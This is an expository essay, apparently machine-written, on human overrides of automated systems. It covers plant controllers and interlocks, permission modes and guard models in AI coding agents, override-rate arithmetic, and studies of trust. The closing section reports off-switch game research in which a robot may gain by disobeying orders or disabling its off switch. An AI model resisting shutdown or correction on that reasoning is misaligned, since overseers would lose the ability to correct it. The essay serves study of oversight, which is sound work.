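# Human overrides of automated systems: when they cancel the gain, and what override rates reveal about the oversight of AI

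## What it means to override an automated system

A person overrides an automated system by cancelling or replacing something it has done or is about to do. Householders override thermostats, judges override computed risk scores, and programmers now override AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks by running commands and editing files. People have the right to override because automated systems make mistakes, but people make mistakes too, and some of their overrides cancel a correct action. The process industries (oil refining, chemicals, paper) have dealt with this problem for decades, and an ordinary day in a plant illustrates most of it.

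Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, describe an example from their work at the control-systems company Honeywell. An operator on the night shift changes how strongly one controller reacts, because the plant is running at full throughput and the cool night leaves room for it. Nobody tells the day shift. By morning the plant is supposed to be saving energy instead, and the retuned controller sets off one alarm after another. The new operator has a decent reason to put it in manual, and doing so calms things down. But the plant loses some energy efficiency, and he has to keep adjusting the controller by hand for the rest of the shift, which distracts him from his other duties.

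### Feedback control and manual mode

The controller in that story could be almost any kind, but suppose it holds a reactor's temperature by moving a heating valve. It works with a measurement (the current temperature), a setpoint (the desired temperature) and an output (how far to open the valve). In automatic mode, the controller keeps recalculating the output from the gap between the setpoint and the measurement. Engineers call this feedback control, or a closed loop, because each change to the valve affects the next measurement.

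Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a simulated chemical plant whose reactor has a loop of exactly this sort, and its published settings make the arithmetic easy to follow. Once a minute the controller computes

output = b + K × e + I

where b is the normal valve setting (0.61 here), e is the gap in degrees, K is a fixed gain of 0.03 per degree, and I is a running total that grows for as long as the gap lasts. If the reactor is 2 degrees too cold, the middle term raises the heating at once from 0.61 to 0.67. If the gap stayed at 2 degrees, the running total would add the same amount again about every seven minutes. The running total is what finally closes the gap, since it stops growing only when the gap is gone. (Engineers call this a PI controller, for proportional and integral. With a third term that reacts to the speed of change it becomes a PID controller, the standard type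 in industry.)

In manual mode the formula no longer moves the valve. The valve stays where the operator last set it, even if the temperature drifts, until someone notices and changes it. When Vyas and Mercangöz disturbed the temperature of the plant's feed for 40 minutes, the automatic controllers kept the temperatures they regulate within 0.16 degrees of target. In manual mode, an operator has to make those corrections himself, in addition to his other work. A refinery or paper mill has between 500 and 5,000 such controllers, by Desborough and Miller's count, so nobody can do this for many of them at once.

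Many plants run a second layer of automation above the single-loop controllers. It usually relies on model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to predict how its many variables will move together. This layer adjusts the setpoints of the controllers below it and seldom moves a valve directly. Its purpose is mostly economic. The best operating point tends to lie close to some limit, such as the most cooling a condenser can supply, and that limit moves with the weather and the feedstock. According to the automation society ISA, the automated layer moves the process back when a limit tightens and forward again when it eases, while operators doing the same job by hand stay further from the limit and make fewer adjustments, which usually lowers capacity, yield or quality, or uses more energy.

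### Override, bypass and utilisation

People in industry use several words for setting automation aside, often interchangeably. The *Functional Safety Glossary* from Petro Solutions, a consultancy, puts "bypass", "override", "defeat", "inhibit" and "muting" under one entry. For measurement, overrides and bypasses need to be distinguished. An override cancels or replaces one output or action of an automated system, and the system carries on with the next. A bypass switches the system off, or sets it so that it no longer acts. The day-shift operator bypassed his controller, so however many times he moved the valve afterwards, he was not overriding it, because it produced no further output.

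Utilisation is the share of time, or of decisions, in which people leave the automated system in charge. The override rate is the share of the system's outputs, right or wrong, that people override. A bypass lowers utilisation but can leave the override rate at zero, which is one reason to look at both. The realised gain is the improvement measured with the system in use, and it can fall well short of the improvement predicted without overrides.

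Even utilisation is hard to interpret, because operators can set automation aside without changing a controller's mode. Besides mode changes, Desborough and Miller list changing a setpoint, changing the signal to the valve directly, and changing the limits or cost figures that the optimising layer uses. Operators make hundreds of such interventions in a shift. Whether one counts as an override depends on whose decision it replaces. Choosing the setpoint of a stand-alone temperature controller is the operator's job, so it isn't an override. If the optimising layer had computed that setpoint and he enters another, he has overridden the optimiser, but the temperature controller still fully controls its valve.

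*Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* (2017) describes a control system that builds in this difference through two levels of handover. At the first level, the operator fixes one setpoint and the coordinating program optimises the rest around it. At the second, the operator takes direct control of an actuator, such as a valve, and the local controller loses that input. The refrigerator keeps running under partial automation in both cases, so a record of only "on" or "off" would not show what the operator had taken over.

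Tightened limits are the hardest kind of override to detect from records. The optimiser may move a flow only between a lower and an upper bound set by the operator. If he brings the bounds close together, the optimiser keeps calculating but can barely change the flow. That is a bypass by the definition above, yet the system still registers as running. The industry's usual measure of utilisation, the service factor, is the percentage of time the application is on, and Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls* warns that applications commonly stay on in a badly degraded state. The article, written by a consultant who sells control technology, favours counting operators' interventions and tracking how much the optimiser actually moves instead.

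When a system only gives advice, a person can override it by doing nothing. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training system for plants that separate air into its gases. When the trainee asks for help, the screen shows a recommended value beside each current one, and the trainee makes every move. Ignoring the recommendation causes no mode change or alarm, so finding such an override requires comparing what the system recommended with what the person did next.

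### Working systems and protective systems

Besides the automation that runs the process, plants have a second kind that monitors for dangerous conditions and intervenes only when one occurs, forcing the process towards a safe state. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, the reactor normally runs at about 336 K (63 °C), and the highest setpoint anyone may request is 340 K. If the temperature reaches 348 K, a protective interlock overrides the temperature controller, cuts the heating and starts emergency cooling. The interlock stays in force until the reactor has cooled below 345 K and someone requests a reset.

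Engineers try hard to keep ordinary controls separate from the safety system. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, calls for the two to be separate and independent wherever a failure of the ordinary controls would require the safety system to act more often. The main reason, according to the 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for functional safety, is that a single fault could otherwise disable both.

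One fault in the simulated plant shows the benefit of keeping the interlock separate from the pressure controller. The reactor should run at 3.0 bar, but the sensor that feeds the controller starts to read 1.2 bar too low. The controller therefore closes the vent to raise the pressure, and the screen would not show 3.0 again until the true pressure reached 4.2 bar. The interlock does not use that sensor, and at a true 4.0 bar it cuts the heating and opens the vent fully. An operator who distrusts the controller and switches it to manual is right. But if he trusts the screen, decides that the interlock has tripped for no reason and disables it, he removes the only thing in the plant that is acting on the true pressure. Both are acts of human control over a machine, and a log might well record them under the same heading.

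AI agents come with the same pair. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, does the work, and a setting described in Anthropic's *permission modes* determines how its actions are checked. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and asks the user to approve them through a permission prompt. Although "manual" in a plant means that a person does the work, in this mode the agent still does it and the person checks. In auto mode, an automated guard takes over most of the checking. This guard is a second language model that reviews the riskier actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous, such as sending private data to an outside address. A third mode, bypassPermissions, turns off the prompts and nearly all the safety checks.

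A user who rejects a proposed command overrides the agent. A user who lets one blocked action through overrides the guard that blocked it. Starting a session in bypassPermissions mode instead bypasses the protection, so the agent acts with fewer checks. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, both keep overrides of the guard narrow. In Claude Code, a user who clears a block in conversation must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. In Codex, the user can pick one denied action from a list and allow a single retry. The retry still goes through the reviewing model, which, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, may refuse it again if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial. Codex also has a full-access setting, which OpenAI describes as removing both the approval prompts and the limits on files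 and network.

| What the person does | In a plant | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides the working system | Replaces a setpoint the optimiser chose | Rejects a proposed command |
| Bypasses the working system | Puts the controller in manual | Stops the agent and does the task by hand |
| Overrides the protection | Cancels one trip | Allows one blocked action |
| Bypasses the protection | Disables the interlock | Switches the guard off |

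Guards on AI agents resemble pressure interlocks only to a point. An interlock compares one number with a threshold, while the guards are themselves language models, which can misjudge a case and may share weaknesses with the agents they check. Vendors try to make the guards somewhat independent of the agents. Claude Code, for example, withholds from its guard the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so that hostile text in them cannot sway the guard directly. OpenAI's reviewer does see relevant content of this kind.

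### Two ways to be wrong

"Human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve, or can stop, what an automated system does. The phrase covers both a programmer who answers a prompt before every command and a plant operator who watches a process that runs without him and steps in when something looks odd. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) suggest that AI should decide alone on routine matters, make proposals under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support human decisions when the risk is high.

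Adding a person to an automated system does not guarantee that the person helps. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate the layer where the task is done from the layer where people oversee it, and they judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. In their account, someone who has responsibility but lacks that control provides only an illusion of it.

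An overseer can fail by overriding a system that is right, which loses the system's benefit and may itself do damage, or by approving a system that is wrong. Psychologists call one cause of the second failure automation bias. People with this bias give an automated output more weight than it deserves, so they follow it against other evidence or stop looking for problems it has not flagged. A high approval rate alone does not establish automation bias, since people may approve for other reasons. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes partly to reflex, but most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands that deserved approval.

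The first failure can be just as harmful, and it is not limited to humans. In Vyas and Mercangöz's experiments, AI agents tried to rescue a simulated plant from 20 combinations of faults. With the smallest of the four language models they tested, the plant shut down in 13 of the 20 when nothing vetted the agent's actions. Fixed rules that rejected inadmissible actions cut the number to 7. When a language model judged the actions instead, the plant shut down in 15, more than with no check. This result comes from one small model in one simulated plant, but it illustrates that the value of a veto depends on the judgement behind it.

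Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 30 are dangerous. One supervisor rejects exactly those 30, while another rejects 30 harmless commands and lets every dangerous one through. Both have an override rate of 3%. To tell them apart, we need other measures, such as the catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that people override. Calculating these measures requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

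The cruder numbers have mostly been good enough for plant engineers, because their working controllers are usually worth having on, separate interlocks cover the worst cases, and a loop left in manual is a sign that something needs fixing. In one large survey, 36% of controllers were in manual or stuck at a limit for much of the time. With an AI agent, however, a low override rate could mean either that the agent is reliable or that its supervisor is inattentive. The consequences of stepping in also differ. Rejecting an agent's command often leaves the files as they were, while putting a controller in manual means that somebody must keep steering the process. It is therefore unclear whether the industrial pattern, in which people's interventions cancel much of the gain from automation, also holds for people who oversee AI, and whether an override rate could show it if it did.

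## A model of when overriding cancels the gain

People can cancel the gain from an automated system by leaving it off too much of the time, or by leaving it on almost always but overriding a few outputs that are mostly correct. These two cases require different calculations. Overrides are naturally measured in hours when an operator puts a controller in manual for a shift, and in decisions when a judge receives risk scores or a programmer answers permission prompts.

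### Hours in automatic

Let G be what the automation earns in an hour of automatic operation, compared with the way people ran the plant before they had it. Let D be what an hour of takeover loses against the same baseline, and let u be the utilisation. The average hour then brings

realised gain = u × G − (1 − u) × D

which is zero when u = D / (G + D).

If D is zero, a plant that uses its automation 60% of the time gets 60% of the gain. It can lose the whole gain only if takeover hours go worse than ordinary manual operation used to. That might happen because the operator is out of practice, or because he takes over during a disturbance, when the plant is already close to a limit. If a takeover hour loses as much as an automatic hour gains, the whole gain disappears at 50% utilisation, and if it loses three times as much, the gain disappears at 75%. D can also be negative, when the operator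 steps in because the controller is failing and does better than ordinary manual operation used to.

This formula has a weakness: it counts all hours as equally valuable. An optimiser probably earns most when a limit is moving, and operators may be most inclined to take over then. Suppose the automation could earn $1,000 over 100 hours, with $800 of it in 20 eventful hours. If operators take over in those 20 hours, utilisation looks healthy at 80%, but the plant gets only $200, or 20% of the benefit. If they take over in 20 quiet hours instead, the plant gets $950.

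Those figures leave out any harm that takeovers themselves do. The G in the formula should be the average over the hours when the system is on, which utilisation alone doesn't show. If G averaged $10 an hour whether or not the system was on, a takeover hour would have to lose $40 to cancel the gain at 80% utilisation. But if operators take over in the eventful hours and G averages only $2.50 in the rest, a loss of $10 is enough.

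### Single decisions

For decisions, let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, and let c be the catch rate. The false override rate f is the share of right outputs that people override. The override rate r adds up the two kinds:

r = (1 − e) × f + e × c

Uncaught errors make up e × (1 − c) of all decisions. Override precision, the share of overrides in which the system was wrong, is e × c / r.

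Whether overriding pays depends on three losses. L_m is the loss from a missed error and L_f the loss from a false override. L_r is what an error still costs after someone has caught it, since the work may need redoing. If nobody overrides anything, the average loss per decision is e × L_m. Overriding saves L_m − L_r on every error caught and adds L_f for every right output overridden, so it pays when

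e × c × (L_m − L_r) > (1 − e) × f × L_f

Dividing both sides by r turns the quantities into shares of all overrides, and rearranging gives the break-even:

e × c / r > L_f / (L_f + L_m − L_r)

In words, override precision has to exceed a threshold that only the losses determine. (This assumes that a caught error costs less than a missed one.)

Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time and two reviewers each override 5% of its outputs. One reviewer catches 90% of the errors and the other catches 5%. If a missed error causes a loss of 10 units, and a caught error or a false override causes a loss of 1 unit, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 10 − 1), or 10%.

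| Per 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong | Catch rate 90% | Catch rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 500 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 20 (0.2% of all cases) | 190 (1.9%) |
| Right outputs overridden | 320 | 490 |
| Override precision | 36% | 2% |
| Total loss (2,000 with no overrides) | 700 | 2,400 |

Results are worse with the weaker reviewer than with no reviewer. He does no better than chance, overriding 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, so his precision equals the system's error rate. Yet he has the same override rate as a colleague who cuts the losses by almost two thirds.

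The threshold varies greatly between settings. It is 50% when there are two possible answers and all mistakes are equally bad. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which people judged whether statements were truthful after seeing the verdicts of a model that was right about 90% of the time. The people were right 76% of the time, so they must have made about 14 more false overrides than correct ones per 100 verdicts. With only about 10 errors to catch, their override precision can't have been much above 30%, and they would have done better to accept every verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model of advice-taking to reach a similar conclusion, that when the AI is more accurate than the person, leaning towards acceptance can help even if the person is poor at telling good advice from bad.

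When false overrides do little harm, the threshold is close to zero, and a supervisor can be wrong most of the time without cancelling the gain. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI supervisors that could interrupt other AI agents. The least discriminating supervisor raised false alarms on 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed, but its interventions changed the results of those runs by less than a point.

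The reverse is true of protective systems. Suppose an unnecessary interlock trip causes a production loss of 1 unit, while wrongly cancelling a genuine trip causes a loss of 1,000. An operator who cancels trips then needs an override precision above 99.9% to reduce losses overall. This is a good reason to make a controller easy to put in manual and an interlock hard to defeat, even if the same operator uses both with the same judgement.

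So far the model leaves out the effort of checking. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes it in a rule for deciding which fields of a scanned document a person should review. If a review takes effort k, an escaped error does harm L (in the same units), and a reviewed field is still wrong with probability h, then review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds h + k / L. If L is 100 times k and 0.5% of reviewed fields are still wrong, fields with less than a 1.5% chance of error should skip review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to a language model that reviews another model's drafts. The reviewing model's instructions count each lookup as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours. Checking a whole draft takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check is worthwhile only if more than 27 / 600,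 or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

### What happens as the machine improves

When a machine improves, overrides have fewer errors to catch, but people have just as many right outputs to override by mistake. The ratio of correct to false overrides equals the ratio of wrong to right outputs, multiplied by c / f. For the better reviewer in the table, c / f is about 28. If his skill stays the same, 87% of his overrides are correct with a machine that is wrong 20% of the time, 36% at 2% and 5% at 0.2%. With the losses used above, his overrides do net harm at error rates below about 0.4%, although his override rate there is still about 3.4%, down from 5%.

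Designers of alarms met this problem long ago. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that even a sensitive alarm with few false positives will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are rare. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate limits systems that watch computers for break-ins more than the detection rate does. Likewise, when a good machine's errors become ten times rarer, the person overseeing it must cut his false override rate roughly tenfold to keep the same precision. Catching more errors can't make up for it, because c cannot exceed 100%.

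One remedy is to override only where errors are likely. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) gives an automated example, in which a language model could overturn the majority vote among several candidate plans. When it could intervene freely, it did more harm than good, because lopsided majorities were usually right. When it could intervene only in close votes, the result was 1,145 correct plans, against 1,141 for the majority vote alone. The cut-off for a "close" vote was chosen after the results were in, so even this small gain may be overstated. Still, this section's model supports the remedy, because e is an average, and a reviewer who knows where the errors cluster faces a much higher e there.

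The assumption that c stays fixed as e falls is probably too generous to human reviewers, for at least three reasons.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Rarer errors need not do more damage in total, since with fifty times fewer targets and four times the miss rate, about a twelfth as many get through. But the reviewer contributes less, because they catch a smaller share of the errors.

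The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, including pairs of different people whom commercial face-recognition software had matched. Under a strict setting the software makes fewer false matches, but the remaining ones pair people who look very alike. The volunteers accepted under 10% of the false matches from the loosest band of settings and over 20% of those from the strictest. They never saw the software's verdict, so deference to it can't explain the difference. They also rejected a third of the genuine matches, though this may be partly an artefact of the experiment, in which nine of every twelve pairs showed different people. If reviewers with these error rates checked a system whose matches were wrong once in a thousand, only two or three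 of every thousand rejections would be correct.

Finally, a sensible person puts less effort into checking a machine that is seldom wrong. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer with other work waiting should skip any draft whose risk of error is below a certain level, and should spend more time on drafts above it as the risk rises. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person gains by deferring to an AI somewhat less accurate than he is if a correct decision earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and thinking takes effort. The accuracy gap he should tolerate is the burden of that effort divided by the reward plus the penalty. With a reward and a penalty of 1 each and an effort burden of 0.1, he defers to an AI up to five percentage points less accurate than himself. This is reasonable given his incentives, but the reward and penalty he faces may be much smaller than the harm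 a mistake does to everyone else.

### How overriding hides the evidence

Using the break-even requires knowing e, c and f, which the people doing the overriding are often badly placed to find out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that institutions see and respond to only the errors that reviewers catch. In the table above, the careful reviewer reports 180 errors and the careless one reports 10. A manager who read only those reports would think the careless reviewer's machine was 18 times more reliable, although the two machines are identical.

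*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) asks whether a supervisor can learn from long experience whether a machine is better than she is. In the model, a doctor decides for each patient whether to perform a biopsy. She has her own impression, the machine makes a prediction, and either may be wrong. The machine is either better or worse than she is, and she doesn't know which. If she knew, she would follow the better of the two whenever they disagreed. She always does what seems best for the current patient and never experiments. The crucial assumption is that she finds out whether the machine was right, and revises her opinion of it, only when she does the biopsy.

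An example with invented numbers that fit their conditions shows how a doctor can lose trust in the better of two types of machine. Suppose one patient in ten is ill. The better type flags 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, and the worse type flags 70% and 30%. The doctor's machine is the better type, but she doesn't know this. While she trusts it, she does biopsies only on the patients it flags, who out of 1,000 are 90 ill and 90 healthy. Each confirmed illness multiplies the odds she gives to the machine being the better type by 1.29, but each needless biopsy cuts those odds to a third, so her trust collapses. Checking the 810 healthy patients whom the machine correctly cleared would have more than restored her trust, but she never does.

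So she goes back to her own judgement, which we can suppose is right for 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones. She now does biopsies on 260 patients, and the machine turns out to be right for 234 of them, including many healthy people she would not have biopsied if she had followed it. Her trust recovers and she follows the machine again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the condition is rare enough (with these numbers, below about 33% of patients), her trust rises and falls forever, so she keeps going back to overruling the better machine without ever dismissing it for good.

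The doctor can also make the opposite mistake with a machine that is worse than she is. If the condition is common enough (above about 65% here), most of the machine's positive calls prove correct and she doesn't learn of the cases it misses, so she may become permanently convinced that the machine is better. Whether she does depends on luck in the early cases.

ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) points out that the model produces persistent overriding even without "algorithm aversion", the inherent distrust of machines that observers often blame for it. De Véricourt and Gurkan then add distrust by having the doctor give extra weight to the machine's mistakes. Enough distrust can make her certain that a better machine is worse, but it also protects her from coming to trust a machine that really is worse.

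The paper's subtitle, *You May Never Know*, is stronger than its mathematics in one respect. The failure requires both missing outcomes and a doctor who ignores what she could infer from the cases she leaves unchecked. The two types of machine would agree with her own judgement at different rates, so even an unverified prediction gives her some information about which type she has. In their appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan show that if she uses this information properly, she eventually learns the machine's type. She also learns it if she sees the outcome for every patient, and giving the unverified cases enough weight, short of full weight, can be sufficient too. Learning from unverified predictions requires her to know her own accuracy and that of both types of machine, which real supervisors seldom do. The two-type model also leaves out machines that improve with each update or are better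 on some cases and worse on others.

How far the result carries over depends on which outcomes people can observe. A plant operator who takes over a temperature loop still sees the temperature, but not what the controller would have done with it. A programmer who rejects an agent's command usually never learns whether it would have caused harm, but may find out that an approved command was a mistake. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that when earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes, the observed cases are not a random sample, and a system's accuracy on them can mislead. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that comparing people with algorithms is harder because a judge may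 have acted on information that nobody recorded. One direct way around these problems is to plant known errors, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends, and count how many the reviewer catches.

### What obedience costs

The analysis so far assumes that the machine gives way when a person overrides it. If people override badly, perhaps it sometimes shouldn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the simplest version of this problem. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a person decide whether to switch the robot off. The robot has the same goal as the person but is uncertain whether the action is good.

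Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 otherwise. Acting at once brings +2 on average. Waiting for a person who always decides correctly brings +6, since the bad actions never happen. If the person is wrong 25% of the time, waiting still brings +3.5, and the advantage disappears only when the error rate reaches 40%. At that point half of the person's overrides are correct, which is the break-even precision when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. But if the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, acting brings +8, while waiting for a person who is wrong 25% of the time brings only +6.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need to balance the robot's uncertainty, because a robot that is too certain, and knows that the person is error-prone, has less reason to let itself be switched off, while one that is too uncertain defers so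 much that it is of little use.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) let the robot learn from the person's orders over many rounds. Both are rewarded for the same things, but only the person knows what those are. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The person is "noisily rational", meaning that they are more likely to order better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The robot uses the past orders to estimate what the person values, then picks the action that scores best on that estimate. Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and autonomy advantage as the extra reward the robot earns compared with always obeying.

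An always-obedient robot has an autonomy advantage of zero by definition, because it repeats all the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse than this on average, and obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Over time, it approaches the maximum possible advantage and follows an order only when the order is optimal. The more errors a person makes, the more a fully obedient robot loses in the long run compared with the best possible one. But the best robot also takes longer to achieve this gain, because careless orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

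These proofs assume the robot has the right model of what people care about. Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when it doesn't. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it should, but still ended up with the full advantage. When the model lacked something the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should and could do worse than if it had just followed orders. This is dangerous because the robot is most likely to resist when it ought to give way. For example, an operator might keep backing a unit away from its limit because a pump sounds rough. If the optimiser has no variable for the sound of a pump, his corrections look like noise, and an optimiser free to discount them would keep doing so.

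Milli and colleagues propose a safeguard based on one simple way of estimating what the person wants, which is to pick the values under which the orders so far are most probable. A robot that does this should agree with almost any first order, because some set of values nearly always makes a single order the best choice. So the robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks in each round whether its model, fitted to that order alone, would have chosen the same action. If the model often fails this test, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the safeguard when its model had gaps, and just as well when it had none. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

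The simulations differ greatly from a refinery or a coding agent. Each round is independent of the last, so an act of disobedience can't do lasting damage or prevent a later correction. The robot also shares the person's goals from the start, whereas people often want an off switch because they doubt that a system shares their goals. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI can always safely defer to a person who is perfectly rational and fully informed. But if the person sees only part of the situation, the AI may do better by disabling the switch, even when the two share the same goals and the person makes no mistakes with the information they have.

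## How often plant operators switch controllers off, and what it costs

An engineer applying the utilisation formula to a real plant needs to know how much of the time the automation is on and what the plant loses when it is off. Control engineers have published figures on the time in use since at least 1993. The losses are much harder to measure, and most of the published figures are estimates, many from companies that sell a remedy.

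### Single controllers

In one of the largest surveys, from about 2000, Honeywell assessed 26,000 PID controllers in plants around the world. Desborough and Miller report that it rated only about a third of them acceptable or better (16% excellent and 16% acceptable), 22% fair and 10% poor. It classed the other 36% as open loop, meaning that they spent much of their time doing nothing.

A controller counted as open loop if, for more than 30% of the record, it was in manual or its output was stuck at a limit. Operators choose manual mode, but a controller's output may be stuck because its valve is already fully open. Desborough and Miller write elsewhere that operators had taken "almost thirty percent" of controllers out of automatic. The controllers stuck at a limit may account for the gap between this figure and the open-loop figure, but Desborough and Miller don't explain it.

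The 30% threshold also makes it hard to work out utilisation from the result. The average controller could have been out of action for anywhere from about 11% of the time, if the open-loop controllers only just met the threshold and the others never left automatic, to 55%, if the open-loop controllers never worked and the others fell just short of the threshold.

Desborough and Miller add that some of these controllers belonged in manual, such as one for a bypass flow that the plant uses only during startup. They thought many of the others were obsolete or could not run in automatic because of an operating problem.

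Eastman Chemical's experience suggests that this caveat matters a great deal. *A practical approach for large-scale controller performance assessment, diagnosis, and improvement* (Paulonis and Cox, 2002) describes a system that Eastman built to monitor 14,000 controllers in 40 plants. About 30% were in manual at any time, much like the rest of the industry, but the "vast majority" of these were in manual for reasons other than poor performance. Some belonged to processes that weren't running. Others were unnecessary in the current operating mode, served only to hold data, or had fallen out of use as the plant changed. The controllers that were switched on seem to have been the bigger problem at Eastman, since 41% of them rated only fair or poor, but Paulonis and Cox warn that other companies may differ.

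The newest survey with figures on controller mode is Nash's *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights into control loop performance* (2020). Nash is president of Control Station, which sells software for monitoring control loops. In data from 116 plants, 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their designated mode, and another 5% left it occasionally. Nash compares this with a 1993 article in which David Ender, the president of another control company, put the share of controllers in manual at over 30%.

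| Source | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ender, as quoted by Nash | Projects at hundreds of plants | Running in manual | Over 30% |
| Desborough and Miller | 26,000 controllers | In manual or stuck at a limit for over 30% of the record | 36% |
| Paulonis and Cox | 14,000 controllers at one company | In manual at a given moment | About 30% |
| Nash | 116 plants | Outside designated mode most of the time | 14% |

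Some of the fall from 30% to 14% is probably real, since control systems have improved. But Nash's measure leaves out controllers that engineers meant to be in manual, which made up much of the total at Eastman. The plants he measured are all customers of a monitoring company, so they may look after their controllers better than most. Nash calls Ender's figures anecdotal.

Rice (2026), in *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line*, describes a larger dataset, Control Station's analysis of nearly 200 plants, but does not report how many controllers run in manual. Other sources still cite the old number. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) repeats a claim that 30% of loops run in manual and only 25% improve the process, and Siemens advertises its loop analysis by saying that "about one third" are in manual.

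### Optimisers

Desborough and Miller's figures are worse for the optimising layer. They report that as many as 30% of model predictive controllers were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar number "effectively inoperative" by tightening the controllers' limits. Taken at face value, this means up to 60% of these expensive systems were doing little or nothing. The figures are about 25 years old, and the paper doesn't give the number of applications behind them. PTQ's *ERTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* (2025) still describes advanced control in refineries as often underused, or turned off when it drifts, but gives no count.

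The uptime figures look much better. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites a survey, reported by Shell, in which advanced control was on 86% of the time, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon that found an average of 77%. The article also says these applications commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. Its author, David Shook, was chief technical officer of Matrikon, which sold monitoring software, and he took all three figures from earlier papers.

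Shook also says that 25% of applications fail within months and 40% fail within about three years for lack of support and monitoring. Another 25% have good support but no monitoring, and continue to deliver a reduced benefit. The remaining 10% have both, and their benefit grows over time.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If 65% of applications fail within about three years, average uptime should be far below 77%, unless the uptime surveys left out abandoned applications or "fail" means that an application stops earning money while still switched on. The second possibility would also help explain how plants with uptimes of around 80% could lose half the value. If the benefit were proportional to uptime, they would lose only about a fifth. The rest of the loss would have to occur while the optimiser is on, or result from operators switching it off in the hours when it is worth most.

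An optimiser that is switched on may still earn little because nobody maintains it. The consultant Dhaliwal writes in *Making APC Work* that engineers at operating plants often spend only 15–20% of their time on advanced control. An optimiser may also earn little because the plant's market has changed. Shook gives the example of one that engineers tuned when the plant could sell everything it made. When demand falls and the plant aims to cut costs instead, the best operating point lies against different limits, where the old tuning and models may work badly.

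### How engineers estimate the loss

*Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) summarises the reasoning behind most estimates of what good control is worth as reducing variability and then moving the average closer to the limit. Suppose a product may contain at most 5% of an impurity, and removing the impurity takes energy. If the impurity level has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, an operator might aim for 4%, two standard deviations below the limit. If better control halves the standard deviation, the operator can aim for 4.5% with the same risk of a bad batch. If each tenth of a point saves $50,000 of energy a year, the controller is worth $250,000 a year.

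That last step assumes that someone moves the target. If the operator keeps aiming for 4%, the product is steadier but the plant saves almost nothing. The estimate usually also assumes that the controller stays on.

Broader estimates are less precise. Nash quotes a 2001 British government report that put the losses from poor control at 2–5% of throughput and 5–15% of energy use. For yield, his text gives 5–10%, but a caption in the same article gives 5–15%. Control Station's *Overall Controller Effectiveness (OCE) Calculator* sets potential savings at 65% of a typical $10,000 investment per loop, with 60% of those savings expected within six months. That comes to $3,900 a loop, calculated from the cost of installing the loop rather than from the plant's output.

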